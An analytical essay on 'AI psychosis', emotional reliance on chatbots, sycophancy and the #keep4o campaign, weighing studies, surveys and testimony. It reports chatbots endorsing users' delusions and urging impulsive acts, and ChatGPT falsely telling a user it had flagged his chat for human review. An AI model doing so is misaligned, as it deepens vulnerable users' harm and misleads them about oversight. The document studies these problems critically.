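In 2025 journalists began using "AI psychosis" for cases in which people became delusional after long conversations with chatbots. Psychiatrists still have not agreed on what the term means. In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler (2026) criticise an early research definition by Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues: the "onset or exacerbation of adverse psychological/psychiatric symptoms" after intense or prolonged use of generative AI. This definition doesn't require psychotic symptoms, so it includes someone with an anxiety disorder who worries more and sleeps worse after weeks of chatbot use, even if she knows her worry is excessive.

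Au Yeung has since narrowed the definition with a partly different team. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, they use "AI-associated psychosis" for psychotic symptoms that begin or get worse in association with heavy chatbot use (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026). The symptoms now have to be psychotic, and "associated" leaves the cause open. Even this term may be too broad, because most known cases involve delusions, with few hallucinations and little of the disordered speech that doctors also look for. Some researchers therefore prefer "AI-associated delusions".

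Au Yeung and colleagues give several reasons for doctors to recognise a separate condition. Psychiatrists would be more likely to ask new patients about chatbots, researchers could count cases by the same criteria, and regulators could log AI-related harms much as they log the side effects of drugs. Recognition might also help patients persuade doctors and insurers that their experience was real. But the evidence comes mainly from press stories and individual case reports, and dramatic cases are more likely to be published. Nobody knows how many people use chatbots just as intensively without trouble. Existing diagnoses may already cover these episodes, with the chatbot as one source of stress among others. The team also warns of looping effects, in which people come to understand themselves through a label and change in response to it, perhaps after a chatbot suggests it to them.

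Nielsen and Osler add that delusions on the same subject can come from different illnesses. People with schizophrenia and people with Alzheimer's disease may both believe that their neighbours are spying on them, but the two illnesses may need different treatment. Delusions about machines date back to at least 1810, when an account described James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a mechanical "air loom" was influencing him.

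The historical comparison is limited because an air loom couldn't reply. John Torous, a psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, makes a similar point about radio and television in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* A chatbot can agree with an unreasonable thought and continue the conversation for weeks. Even so, Torous never saw the wave of patients he had expected at his clinic after reading the news. He complains that "any time AI is involved at all, it gets labeled AI psychosis".

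With a computer scientist and a member of a patient advisory board, Torous proposed asking what role the chatbot played. It may be a catalyst that triggers psychosis in someone with no history of it, an amplifier that makes an existing illness worse, a co-author that helps develop a story and encourages risky actions, or the object of the delusion. These roles can overlap, but assigning any of them is a claim that could be wrong. Suppose a man developing schizophrenia decides that his chatbot has supernatural powers. The chatbot is the object of his delusion, and taking it away probably wouldn't stop the illness. Calling it the catalyst is a much stronger claim, which would be weakened if his symptoms began before he used the chatbot.

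For devoted users, the most important boundary is between love and delusion. Au Yeung and colleagues identify a group of reported cases in which people are intensely attached to an AI and believe it returns their feelings. They also cite a July 2026 poll in which roughly 10% to 20% of American adults thought AI systems were already conscious. The ICD-11 does not count beliefs that are normal in a person's culture as delusions, so a belief this common is hard to treat as a symptom on its own. Nielsen and Osler go further and suggest that falling in love with a chatbot may be an appropriate response to a product designed to invite attachment. They fear that the label of delusion will make users hide their experiences from the friends and doctors who could notice real trouble.

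They still see a political use for the term, since it puts pressure on companies that face little regulation. That may be a good reason for campaigners to use it, but it doesn't help a clinician decide who is ill. Their own alternative, "existential drift", is also difficult to test. They use it for a gradual change in someone's sense of what is real, during which the person may still feel rooted in a shared world. A person who hasn't drifted feels the same way, so a researcher would need another sign to tell the two apart.

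### OpenAI's category of emotional reliance

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives a definition that separates healthy engagement from "concerning patterns of use", such as potential signs of "exclusive attachment to the model" at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. The words "at the expense of" are the best part of this definition because they require a loss, so someone who is exclusively attached to ChatGPT but loses nothing by it would not fit.

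Other parts of the definition are looser. "Such as" leaves room for patterns that OpenAI hasn't listed, and "potential signs" may turn out to be nothing. The definition requires a loss, but the company's estimate of how many users are affected does not. It counts "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment", which a contented user could show. In OpenAI's example of a good reply, a user explains why they like talking to AIs more than to real people, which might be a warning sign but isn't yet a loss. The model answers that it is there to add to what people give them, not to replace it.

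OpenAI describes its work on sensitive conversations as a process with five steps:

1. The company defines the problem by mapping types of potential harm.
2. It begins to measure the problem with tests, data from real conversations and "user research".
3. Outside experts in mental health and safety review its definitions and policies.
4. The company retrains the model and changes the product.
5. It measures again and makes further changes where needed.

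Outside clinicians first appear at step 3, where they review a definition that OpenAI has already written and begun to use. They have a larger part in judging the model. More than 170 wrote ideal replies, rated the model's answers or advised on the approach. Users appear at step 2, when the company studies them to find out where risks arise. They have no chance at any of the five steps to say whether the definition describes them. Au Yeung and colleagues recommend a different order for AI-associated psychosis, in which psychiatrists, AI researchers and people with lived experience agree on a working definition before anyone tries to count cases.

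Users have other ways to reach the company. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* names public feedback as one influence on the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an essay from inside OpenAI, promised to hear directly from users and to use what they said in the Spec. But users can comment on how a model should behave without having a say in what counts as harm. Clinicians know much more than most users about how to answer someone in crisis, but their training gives them less authority to judge whether an evening with a chatbot is worse than one with friends.

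OpenAI has kept the category since then but changed the wording. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day as the definition, refers to "unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT", and its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) repeats the phrase. The Model Spec seems to go further. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* quotes OpenAI's Jason Wolfe on a new section about avoiding patterns that could encourage "isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant", without limiting this to "unhealthy" reliance.

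By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) described a stricter threshold for users under 18, with whom the model should not engage in romantic roleplay. With users of any age, the model should not encourage "exclusive or dependency-forming relationships". The card also warns that policies, graders and datasets change, so readers generally shouldn't compare its scores with those in earlier cards. A higher score in a later card could therefore reflect a better model or a changed definition of reliance.

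The scores describe ChatGPT's replies, not its users. In the October 2025 test, automated graders passed 50.7% of the August model's replies on emotional reliance and 97.6% of the October model's. The conversations were deliberately difficult, so this is a large change in how ChatGPT answers people who seem attached to it. The scores don't show whether any of those people saw more of their friends afterwards, or whether they had been seeing too little of them before.

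### Reliance and harm in 114 conversations

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to record what users do separately from what happens to them. Their Taxonomy of Relational Risks has one list of 14 behaviours that may point to overreliance and another of 35 harms, drawn from separate searches of earlier research. They define overreliance as reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy.

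The team applied both lists to 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika, two AI companion services. They left out conversations that were purely storytelling. Three to five coders read each conversation, and the team kept a code if most of them agreed on it. The team counted a harm only if something in the text linked it to the AI, so a user's account of a bad day at work did not count.

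The coders found at least one of the behaviours in 72 conversations (63.2%) and at least one harm in 12 (10.5%). At least 60 of the 72 conversations therefore contained no harm that the coders could see. Treating the behaviours themselves as harm would have meant counting six times as many people as harmed, which is a good reason to keep the two lists separate.

The gap doesn't show that the other users were unharmed. A woman who had stopped sleeping, or stopped answering her friends' calls, would look unharmed unless she mentioned it to the chatbot. Among the donors whose files had usable dates, half had chat histories that spanned a few hours at most, which is too short to reveal harm that builds up over months. The study also can't establish whether the behaviours led to the harms, or how common either is among people who didn't volunteer their conversations.

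Both percentages also depend on the low threshold for coding a behaviour. The most frequent behaviour was sharing details of one's private life, and the one found in the most conversations, 58 of the 72, was treating the AI as a real companion. The coders could also record a benefit as a sign of risk, because feeling less lonely counts if the chatbot fills a gap in human contact. The behaviours closest to what most people mean by dependence were rare. Users expressed less need for human company in five conversations, and only one described being unable to stay away.

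The threshold for harm was also low. The largest category was "negative emotions", which includes frustration with the chatbot. One of the 12 conversations was a brief exchange in which a user turned down a chatbot character's offer of friendship because their senses of humour clashed. The list of harms also includes "dependency" and "attachment", which are themselves forms of reliance. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate dependency partly with a user who thanked her chatbot because talking to it had made her feel much better. They report that emotional dependence on the AI often occurs together with dependency, but at least some of this overlap comes from counting the same thing twice.

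The taxonomy has no matching list of benefits, so it can't show whether anyone was worse off overall. Nguyen and colleagues present the behaviours as a reason to look more closely at someone's situation, not as a diagnosis. They acknowledge that such labels can carry assumptions about how people ought to seek support. They also disclose that co-author Munmun De Choudhury sits on OpenAI's expert council on well-being.

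### What people mean by sycophancy

Suppose a user tells a model that she shouted at a colleague for correcting her arithmetic, and that 15% of 80 is 14. The correct answer is 12, so if the model agrees with her figure, it gives way on the facts. If it praises her rare gift for numbers, it flatters her, and if it tells her the colleague deserved it, it endorses bad conduct. If it says the afternoon sounds miserable and then shows her how to get 12, it is only being warm.

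Giving way on facts is the easiest kind of sycophancy to define, because testers can use questions with known answers. Au Yeung and colleagues describe one test, SycEval, which counts how often a model drops a correct answer in mathematics or medicine to match a user's mistaken belief. Testing for flattery requires a comparison, such as whether the model praises good and bad poems equally. Endorsing bad conduct is harder to define, because someone has to decide which conduct is bad. Much of what OpenAI admitted about the April 2025 update, including fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions, is closest to this kind. It is probably also the most dangerous, and it may hurt people who never used the model. A model can improve on one kind and get worse on another, so a company that reports "less sycophancy" should say which kinds it tested.

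Warmth is sycophantic only when it sacrifices accuracy or the user's interests, and devoted users mostly defend warmth. The #keep4o press release describes GPT-4o as an aid to thinking, which would make little sense as a defence of a model that agreed with wrong answers, and it doesn't argue that flattery is good for people. The campaigners may be mistaken about how GPT-4o behaved, but that is a disagreement about facts.

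Critics can also overlook this distinction. Nielsen and Osler recount that OpenAI made GPT-5 less agreeable, that users found it cold, and that the company made it friendlier again within weeks. They take this as a sign that public alarm matters little if sycophancy keeps people engaged and brings in revenue. That follows only if making the model friendlier also made it more sycophantic. It may have, since training a model to be warmer might also make it give in to users more often. Researchers can test this only if their definition of sycophancy doesn't already include warmth.

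### Three accounts of harm

With sycophancy and reliance defined, someone still has to decide what it means for a user to be worse off. Philosophers disagree about this, and their disagreement matters most for users who say they are happy. For example, a hypothetical widow, Ruth, might talk to a model for two hours every evening and say that her life is better for it.

On one view, harm is felt suffering, so the model harms Ruth only if she feels worse than she otherwise would have. Her report is the best evidence, and it suggests that she has benefited. It isn't conclusive, because she knows how she feels but has to guess how she would have felt without the model. If the company retires the model and she grieves, her grief is a harm on this view, but the view doesn't settle whether to blame the attachment or the retirement.

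Others think that people are harmed when their wishes are frustrated. Suppose Ruth has long wanted to write a history of her village, but hasn't touched the manuscript since she started talking to the model. She could then be happier and still be harmed. This view is harder to apply if she stops wanting to write the book, perhaps because the model has influenced what she wants. Some philosophers therefore count the wishes a person would have if she were well informed, but this lets outsiders overrule Ruth by asserting what she would want if she knew better. It would be fairer to inform her, for instance by showing her that the model praises everyone's chapters as warmly as it praises hers, and see what she does. If she understands this and goes on exactly as before, that counts against the critics.

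On the third account, some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Friendship, health and knowledge are the usual examples. If Ruth used to see her daughter every week and now sees her once a month, she has lost something, even if she doesn't mind. This account best explains the worry about contented users. It is also the easiest to abuse, because a critic who lists human company as a good but leaves out being listened to has prejudged Ruth's case. The harm also depends on how she used to spend those two hours. If she spent them watching television alone, she hasn't given up any company.

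OpenAI's definition mixes these accounts. Relationships and obligations sound like objective goods, while "well-being" could fit any of the three. The harms that Nguyen and colleagues found were mostly bad feelings. A researcher should record the three kinds of loss separately, without having to decide which account is correct, so that a reader who rejects one account can still use the rest of the results.

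All three accounts agree about a user who is miserable, wants to cut down and can't, and is losing friends she wants to keep. Researchers could start there and define a person as dependent on a model if, over at least three months, she has repeatedly tried and failed to use it less and has also lost sleep, income or contact with people she cares about, by amounts set in advance. The three-month minimum is arbitrary but fixed. Like the ICD-11's definition of gaming disorder, this one requires both a loss of control and damage, whereas critics often treat an exclusive attachment as dependence even if it does no damage. Neither Ruth's two hours a day nor grief over a retired model would count as dependence. Meeting the definition would not show that the model caused the losses, since a bereavement could explain both the lost sleep and the late-night conversations.

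The definition would miss people who give up everything else and never try to stop, and these may be the people critics worry about most. Researchers could count them separately, as users with serious losses and no failed attempts to cut down, rather than widen the definition. Researchers could then test the claim that GPT-4o's devoted users are especially prone to dependence. The claim would be weakened if these users met the definition no more often than similar people who use a chatbot mainly for spreadsheets. If they met it much more often, the campaigners would need to explain why.

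## Collecting testimony from everyone affected

Researchers applying a definition of dependence need people to interview, and the easiest to find are those already speaking. Campaigners want a model brought back, members of support groups want help, plaintiffs want damages or an admission of fault, and clinicians want to know how to treat their next patient. People with these motives can still tell the truth, but the motives affect who comes forward and what they mention.

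### What campaigners write on X

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025, the days around GPT-4o's first removal. Two researchers read every post, from 381 accounts in total, and marked it for ten themes, such as companionship or productivity. By Lai's count, about 27% of the posts showed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% reliance on it as a tool, and 6% both. More than half fitted none of the themes.

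The attached users each wrote about a particular individual. One said a companion called Rui was no longer Rui without GPT-4o. Another wanted a chance to say goodbye to Hugh, an "emotional support cryptid". Those who used the model for work described losing a creative partner, or routines they had spent a lot of time building around its quirks.

The 13% figure probably overstates how much people wrote about work. Only 55 posts (3.7%) mentioned productivity or automation, while 143 included a theme called "personal relevance", which covers feeling valued and understood. The grouping is also hard to reconstruct, because one theme the codebook lists under attachment appears in 489 posts, but Lai counts only 402 posts as showing attachment.

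The share of posts also can't be treated as a share of people, because ten accounts wrote 28% of the posts and more than half of the accounts posted only once. One account wrote 79 posts. People were writing for an audience too, and 231 of the posts were replies to Sam Altman.

The #keep4o movement overstates this study's findings. Its press release says that Lai established a "neurological" bereavement comparable to human loss and proved that the protest was mathematically predictable. Lai did not study anyone's brain or conduct interviews, and reported only an association between complaints about losing choice and demands for rights.

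Wu covered a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. Of the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to classify, 40% gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or for opposing changes to it. Each post could count towards two reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and an ongoing relationship | 36.7% |
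| The model's style and the quality of its answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No adequate replacement | 28.2% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25.2% |
| Personalised support and a shared working history | 11.4% |
| Other | 1.6% |

Relationships are the most common concern, but only by a small margin. A person can also object to unfair treatment or a poor replacement without any emotional attachment. The table doesn't show how many posts made the campaign's main public argument, that GPT-4o is an accessibility aid, because Wu groups accessibility with several other concerns under public value.

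GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, classified the posts. Wu has so far checked its categories for reasons on a sample of 200 posts, using five language models and one human reader. Agreement between the human and the majority of the models was fair to good. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 for the six main reasons. But one human reader is a weak check, and language models can agree because they make the same mistakes. Wu has not yet run these checks on users' demands or the general themes of their posts.

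An earlier count suggests that the totals depend heavily on the coding rules. In May 2026 the #Keep4o Community (2026) sent OpenAI a case file describing 61,846 posts from the same eight months, evidently the same collection. It lists 4,951 posts that cite a trusted relationship, compared with Wu's 8,403, and 2,551 that cite the failure of substitutes, compared with Wu's 6,448. The categories may not match exactly, but relationships rank first in both counts, so that ranking is more reliable than any of the totals.

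Lai and Wu also searched the same site for the same hashtag in the same week of August, so their collections probably share hundreds of posts and aren't independent evidence. Neither collection can show whether the posters were dependent on GPT-4o, since nobody asked them about their sleep, money or friends.

### The campaign's own research

The sociologist Phil Brown used the term "popular epidemiology" for research in which ordinary people gather evidence about a health problem themselves, often before officials take it seriously. His best-known example was Woburn, Massachusetts, where parents of children with leukaemia collected and mapped cases near contaminated wells. The #keep4o campaigners have also gathered their own evidence, but mainly to document a benefit and the harm of losing it. Unlike the Woburn parents, who counted diagnosed cancers, they are counting people's reports of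 how they feel.

For *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey*, Duchesne and Xu (2025) analysed answers from 645 people. They recruited respondents in December 2025 through the #keep4o hashtag and a Reddit forum for complaints about ChatGPT, and told them their responses would support "evidence-based advocacy". Both belong to the #keep4o campaign and use GPT-4o as an accessibility aid. They disclose this, publish their questions and code, offer the raw data to other researchers, and warn readers not to generalise to ordinary ChatGPT users.

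Among users with a disability or health condition, 65% called GPT-4o a significant or essential aid. Current users with a condition remembered their wellbeing rising by 4.1 points on a ten-point scale after they began using the model, compared with 3.1 points for those without one. They answered when they felt they had lost reliable access, which could make the earlier period seem better than it was.

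Duchesne and Xu are wrong to compare the size of this effect with that of antidepressants, a comparison the campaign repeats. Their figure measures how closely people's reliance on the model tracks the improvement they remember, whereas the antidepressant figure comes from trials that compared the drugs with a placebo.

The campaign's claims about human contact and therapists come from a much smaller follow-up. Duchesne and Xu emailed people who had already said that they used GPT-4o as an accessibility aid. Half of them, 110 people, replied between 2 and 6 February 2026, days after OpenAI had announced the model's retirement. Of these, 82 people (75%) reported better human relationships and one person (1%) reported worse ones. Only 75 people answered the question about therapists, and about 35 of them (47%) reported a therapist's approval. The press release attributed these percentages to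 a survey of 604 people and left out the smaller numbers.

The most useful result may be about OpenAI's safety measures. Of 421 people still using GPT-4o, 47% said they had lost support at a critical moment because they worried about being switched to another model (55% of those with a condition and 35% of those without). OpenAI could test this against its own records, for instance by checking whether people stop writing after a switch.

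The campaign also keeps an archive of testimonials, the 4o Resonance Library, which grew from about 1,070 entries in February 2026 to more than 1,300 in May. One contributor had irritable bowel syndrome for five years and reports that the symptoms disappeared after two weeks of using GPT-4o. As the Lyme trials showed, symptoms that come and go sometimes improve after almost anything. The case file also lists "medication reduced or eliminated" as a benefit, though a doctor might consider it a warning sign.

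Even in a self-selected survey, a few hundred accounts of specific help from GPT-4o are evidence against the claim that the model only ever flattered people, just as the men in Hooker's study were evidence against another sweeping claim. Researchers can also use the answers to decide what to ask about, including benefits that a clinician might not think of. But the survey can't show what share of users benefited, how much the average user gained, or whether the model caused the benefits.

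### People who say that a chatbot harmed them

Allan Brooks briefly believed that he had found a formula that could take down the internet. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes his attempts to report the episode. ChatGPT told him that it had marked the conversation for human review, which OpenAI later confirmed it cannot do. Brooks then wrote to the company's support team, which told him how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. He wrote again, asking for someone to escalate a report of psychological harm, and received a general message about chatbots making mistakes. A third attempt was also unsuccessful.

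A company that counted its complaints might have filed this one under personalisation. Adler's account is also stronger than most because Brooks let him read more than a million words of transcripts, so he could check what ChatGPT had written.

Brooks now helps moderate a support group run by the Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation. Futurism's *Reality Check* explains that the group doesn't offer therapy. Members support one another after episodes of delusion or mania, and moderators say they have helped several people out of ongoing episodes. The group had around 200 members in January 2026, including relatives and friends, according to an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2026). Another moderator, James, had believed he was talking to a "digital god", according to the broadcast version on Peoria Public Radio (2026). Many of the group's stories involve ChatGPT, but members also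 report unsettling conversations with other chatbots, including Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude.

A support group mostly attracts people who have realised that something went wrong. Someone who still believes he has made a discovery has no reason to join, though his wife might. Members also hear one another's stories and pick up words such as "spiral", so their accounts may grow more alike.

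The sources overlap, too. Brooks appears in newspaper and radio reports, Adler's analysis, the support group and a lawsuit against OpenAI, so a careless reader could count him five times. Researchers also recruit through the same networks. The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* reports that the Human Line Project helped Stanford researchers study 19 people's chats, and that OpenAI and Google partly funded the study. The chatbots in those conversations encouraged grandiose beliefs and used affectionate language. Transcripts are a far more reliable record of what a chatbot wrote than memory is, but researchers can't estimate how often such conversations happen from 19 people found with a support group's help.

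Some people with stories like this don't belong to a group. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes Micky Small, a 54-year-old writer in Los Angeles who went to the beach for a sunset date with someone called Aven, but nobody came. Journalists are more likely to find and print a story this striking than one about a person who slept badly for a month.

Lawsuits select for severity even more strongly, since lawyers prefer cases with serious harm and good records. OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* reports that a court has brought together several mental health cases about ChatGPT in one California proceeding. Bereaved families can describe what the person was like before using the chatbot, and they may have the chat logs. Some will have learned about the chatbot only after the death, while searching for a reason. But a court can make both sides produce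 records and answer questions, which no online forum can do.

People trying to give up chatbots have their own forums, such as r/ChatbotAddiction on Reddit. Members can describe repeated failure to cut down, which is central to any strict definition of dependence and which few other people are likely to volunteer. But people who quit easily don't need such a forum, and those who succeed may stop posting, so people still struggling are probably overrepresented.

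The largest collection of testimony from teenagers is in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), which narrowed 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities to 3,930 and took 17,053 quotations from them. The teenagers described comfort, a chance to explore who they were, and practice for difficult conversations. They also described emotional dependence, chatbots taking the place of friends, and trouble at school. Some felt guilty towards a companion or grieved for it, even though they knew it was artificial.

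Nobody confirmed that these writers were teenagers. GPT-4o mini inferred it from clues such as mentions of exams or parents, and in a test it missed about a quarter of the relevant posts. The researchers also told the model to look first for dependence, distress and difficulty stopping, so the collection can't show how common those problems are. The reports of comfort are more striking because they turned up in a search designed mainly to find problems. The Resonance Library has the opposite slant, so a harm described there would deserve similar attention.

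### What clinicians have seen

*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis, then for personal matters. Over eight weeks he became convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and could predict the stock market well enough to protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT repeatedly supported these beliefs. He wrote to politicians and eventually entered a psychiatric ward. Seven months after leaving the ward, he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

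Doctors had examined this man and found no physical illness or drug use, which rules out more explanations than a forum post could. The timing could still be a coincidence, because mania often first appears at about his age, and someone who is becoming manic may sleep less, talk more and use a chatbot for longer.

Surveys of clinicians should give a broader view, but the available one is hard to interpret. JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* covers 97 submissions from early 2026. In the questionnaire, a third said they had treated someone whose beliefs or symptoms AI had influenced. The published summary instead describes that third as having encountered someone who uses AI for mental health purposes, which is far more common. Asked about "AI psychosis", 62% chose the answer that the term was misleading but the problem concerning, and 9% thought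 the concern overblown.

Members of a society for digital psychiatry are probably more interested in chatbots than most of their colleagues, and those who had seen a case had more reason to reply. Clinicians in general see people ill enough to seek care and rarely meet contented users. Several respondents raised this problem and asked for representative samples. One wrote about the alarming case stories, "But we don't know how they are impacting the majority of people."

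### Comparing 6,270 accounts with 1.2 million users

EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of users have conversations showing heightened emotional attachment in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be about 1.2 million people. Wu found 6,270 campaigning accounts, about one for every 190 of those people.

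OpenAI counted people using any ChatGPT model whose conversations showed signs of attachment in one week, while Wu counted accounts that used a hashtag over eight months. Comparing the two numbers therefore doesn't show that the campaign speaks for half a percent of attached users, or that each person who posts represents 190 others who stay silent. A campaigner who wants GPT-4o for writing fiction might show no sign of attachment, and an attached user might be happy with a newer model.

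The sizes of the two organised groups don't show whether chatbots help more people than they harm. The campaign's 6,270 accounts outnumber the Human Line's 200 members by about 31 to one, but to estimate how many people are affected, a researcher has to divide each number by the share of affected people who speak up. If one devoted user in ten posts under the hashtag, there are about 63,000 devoted users. If one harmed person in a thousand joins the Human Line, there are 200,000 harmed people. Other guesses would make devoted users the larger group, and nobody knows either share. Harmed people may be less likely to speak up, though, because joining the group means recognising what happened and admitting it to strangers, while posting a hashtag takes a minute.

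Neither comparison casts doubt on the experiences. Some accounts may be duplicates or automated, but thousands of people writing in 38 languages are very unlikely to have all invented their fondness for GPT-4o, and Brooks has transcripts to support his account. OpenAI's estimate also suggests that signs of attachment appear in the conversations of people who never joined a campaign. The number of attached users is much less certain. OpenAI warned that conversations of this kind are rare and hard to detect, and NPR could not verify the company's related estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Even an accurate count of attached users would not show how many people were harmed.

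### Who has not spoken

Some of the people affected have died, and those who are still delusional may give a sincere account that is wrong about the main point. Teenagers may be hiding their chatbot use from the parents whose permission a researcher would normally need. OpenAI's employees know things about its users that no outsider does, but confidentiality may prevent them from disclosing them.

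Many more people have no reason to speak. The largest group is probably those who used GPT-4o when it was the default, found it pleasant or slightly annoying, and barely noticed its replacement. Someone who has gradually stopped calling her friends may not have noticed the change, or may not connect it with the chatbot. Her partner may have noticed, but neither a campaign survey nor an analysis of chat logs would include his account.

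Others have reasons to keep quiet. A campaigner who worries about how much she uses the model knows that opponents would quote her. This may be partly why only one person in 110 reported worse relationships. A man who believed he had discovered a new branch of mathematics may not want his employer to find out.

### A sample that would reach silent users

To reach these people, researchers need to start from a list of users instead of waiting for volunteers. OpenAI could provide a list of every adult who sent GPT-4o more than a handful of messages between January and July 2025. That period ends before the first removal, so nobody would be on the list because of the campaign. The list would include free users and those who have since left.

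If 0.15% of users are in the group of interest, a simple random sample of 10,000 replies would include only about 15 of them. Researchers should therefore take half the sample from the heaviest 1% of users and half from everyone else. To correct for the imbalance, they should give each heavy user's answer one ninety-ninth of the weight of anyone else's. They would then have enough heavy users to study closely and could still estimate rates for all users.

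The invitation should be in the user's own language and describe a paid survey about everyday technology, without mentioning GPT-4o, harm or accessibility. A university should hold the answers so that OpenAI can't see who said what. Everyone should get the same questions about gains and losses, including sleep, money, friendships and failed attempts to cut down. Campaigners, Human Line members and people from the quitting forums can suggest experiences to ask about, and the random sample can show how common those experiences are.

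Many people will ignore the invitation, and they may differ from those who reply. The researchers should pick 500 of them at random, offer more money, and ask five questions by phone. If these people are less attached to chatbots than those who replied at once, the first estimates of attachment were too high and need correcting.

OpenAI's list will not include some people, such as teenagers who gave a false age, users of companion apps, and anyone who lives with a heavy user. A household survey could reach many of them. For people too ill to fill in a questionnaire, a group of hospitals could ask every patient with a first episode of psychosis or mania about chatbot use over a fixed period, once the patient is well enough. The hospitals could ask the same questions of patients of similar age with unrelated conditions. Researchers could also interview the families of everyone who died by suicide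 in one region, whether or not anybody suspected that a chatbot was involved.

If OpenAI refuses to share its list, a regulator could still run the household survey. But if it surveyed 20,000 adults and half of them used ChatGPT every week, it would find only about 15 people of the kind OpenAI describes. Fifteen people would be enough to confirm that such users exist outside the campaign and the support groups, but too few to show how most of them are doing.

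## Deciding what each kind of testimony can show

Even with a perfect sample, researchers would still have to decide how far to believe the answers. They would do better to consider what each claim is about than to trust one group over the others, because users, doctors and developers each know some things well and others badly. Someone who writes "GPT-4o saved me", for example, can be right that she feels better but wrong about the cause.

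### Who can answer which question

The person having an experience is the best witness to what it is like. If a woman says that talking to GPT-4o calms her, a psychiatrist who has never met her can't refute that with a general theory about how chatbot users feel. She could still be lying or misremembering, and her messages might show that she was frightened on evenings she now recalls as peaceful.

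Other people can help judge whether a devoted user's life is going well. She knows whether she is content, but her sister may know better whether she has become short-tempered, and her payslips are a better record of her working hours than either woman's memory. Some disagreements, though, are about how much a fact matters. If everyone agrees that she has left her book club, no record can show whether that was a loss, and her opinion should count for more than her sister's.

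She has much less authority on what caused a change, because she can't observe the year she would have had without the model. People often try something new when they feel at their worst, and many of them would have improved anyway. She can say what changed first and what she had already tried, and a doctor can rule out some other explanations. A comparison between similar people, ideally randomly assigned to use the model or not, should override both their accounts of the cause, as well as that of a man who is certain that a chatbot made his brother psychotic.

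Nobody can tell from personal experience how common something is. The Decoder reported that the Human Line Project had compiled roughly 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o. Like the petition's signatures, that count can't be turned into a rate. It also doesn't show that GPT-4o was riskier than other models, since GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for so long that it would probably account for most cases on any such list.

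Deciding what to do depends on values as well as facts. Researchers might find that a warning prevents some crises and irritates many more contented users, but their training doesn't equip them to judge whether that is a good trade. Everyone who would be worse off because of the decision has a claim to be heard. The campaign page *Why Keep4o / Timeline* objects to companies removing models "without public input", and OpenAI wrote after the April 2025 update that it was exploring "broader, democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behaviour. Users could reasonably vote on how warm the default should be, but their vote wouldn't show whether that warmth harms anyone.

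### When disbelief is an injustice

The philosopher Miranda Fricker coined the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where a listener gives a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of prejudice about who she is. A listener who disbelieves her because of good evidence or an honest mistake does her no injustice.

Kidd and Carel (2016) argue in *Epistemic Injustice and Illness* that chronically ill people are especially vulnerable to this. Stereotypes portray them as confused, overemotional or too absorbed in their illness to describe it accurately. Doctors take them less seriously, and after enough rebuffs patients may lose confidence and stop speaking. Kidd and Carel cite a 1984 study of 74 medical visits, in which doctors first interrupted after an average of 18 seconds and let only 17 patients finish their opening statement. Those interruptions lost information, but they may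 not have come from stereotypes, since a hurried doctor might interrupt everyone.

*The value of doing philosophy in mental health contexts* gives a better example of disbelief. Richard Lakeman, a mental health professional, found that while he was in distress, his colleagues took his account of his reactions to a psychiatric drug less seriously than they had taken his word before. They were the same colleagues, and he was well placed to know how he was reacting to the drug.

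Kidd and Carel accept that some conditions, such as dementia and psychosis, do make people less reliable. Their critics Nielsen, Nordgaard and Henriksen go further. In *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare* (2025), they found no study that measured how common epistemic injustice is in medicine, and no agreed test for identifying it. They discuss a woman who said that it "really, really hurts" while a doctor stitched her after childbirth. He replied that he was nearly finished, and he gave her no anaesthetic. He may have dismissed her pain, or he may have judged that the injections would hurt more than one last stitch, but nobody reports having asked him. They argue that if a patient's feeling of being disbelieved were enough to prove prejudice, no evidence could count against the charge.

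The same caution applies to devoted users, whose feeling of being dismissed doesn't show why someone dismissed them. Researchers could investigate by showing people the same complaint, for example that ChatGPT has become worse at following a long argument, and randomly attributing it to either a programmer or someone who calls the model a companion. If readers believed the programmer more, they would be doubting the companion user because of who she is. Heavy users may be more likely than others to be in trouble, but that wouldn't justify the doubt, because it is little evidence of whether one of them can notice a change in the answers.

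### Testimony turned into a symptom

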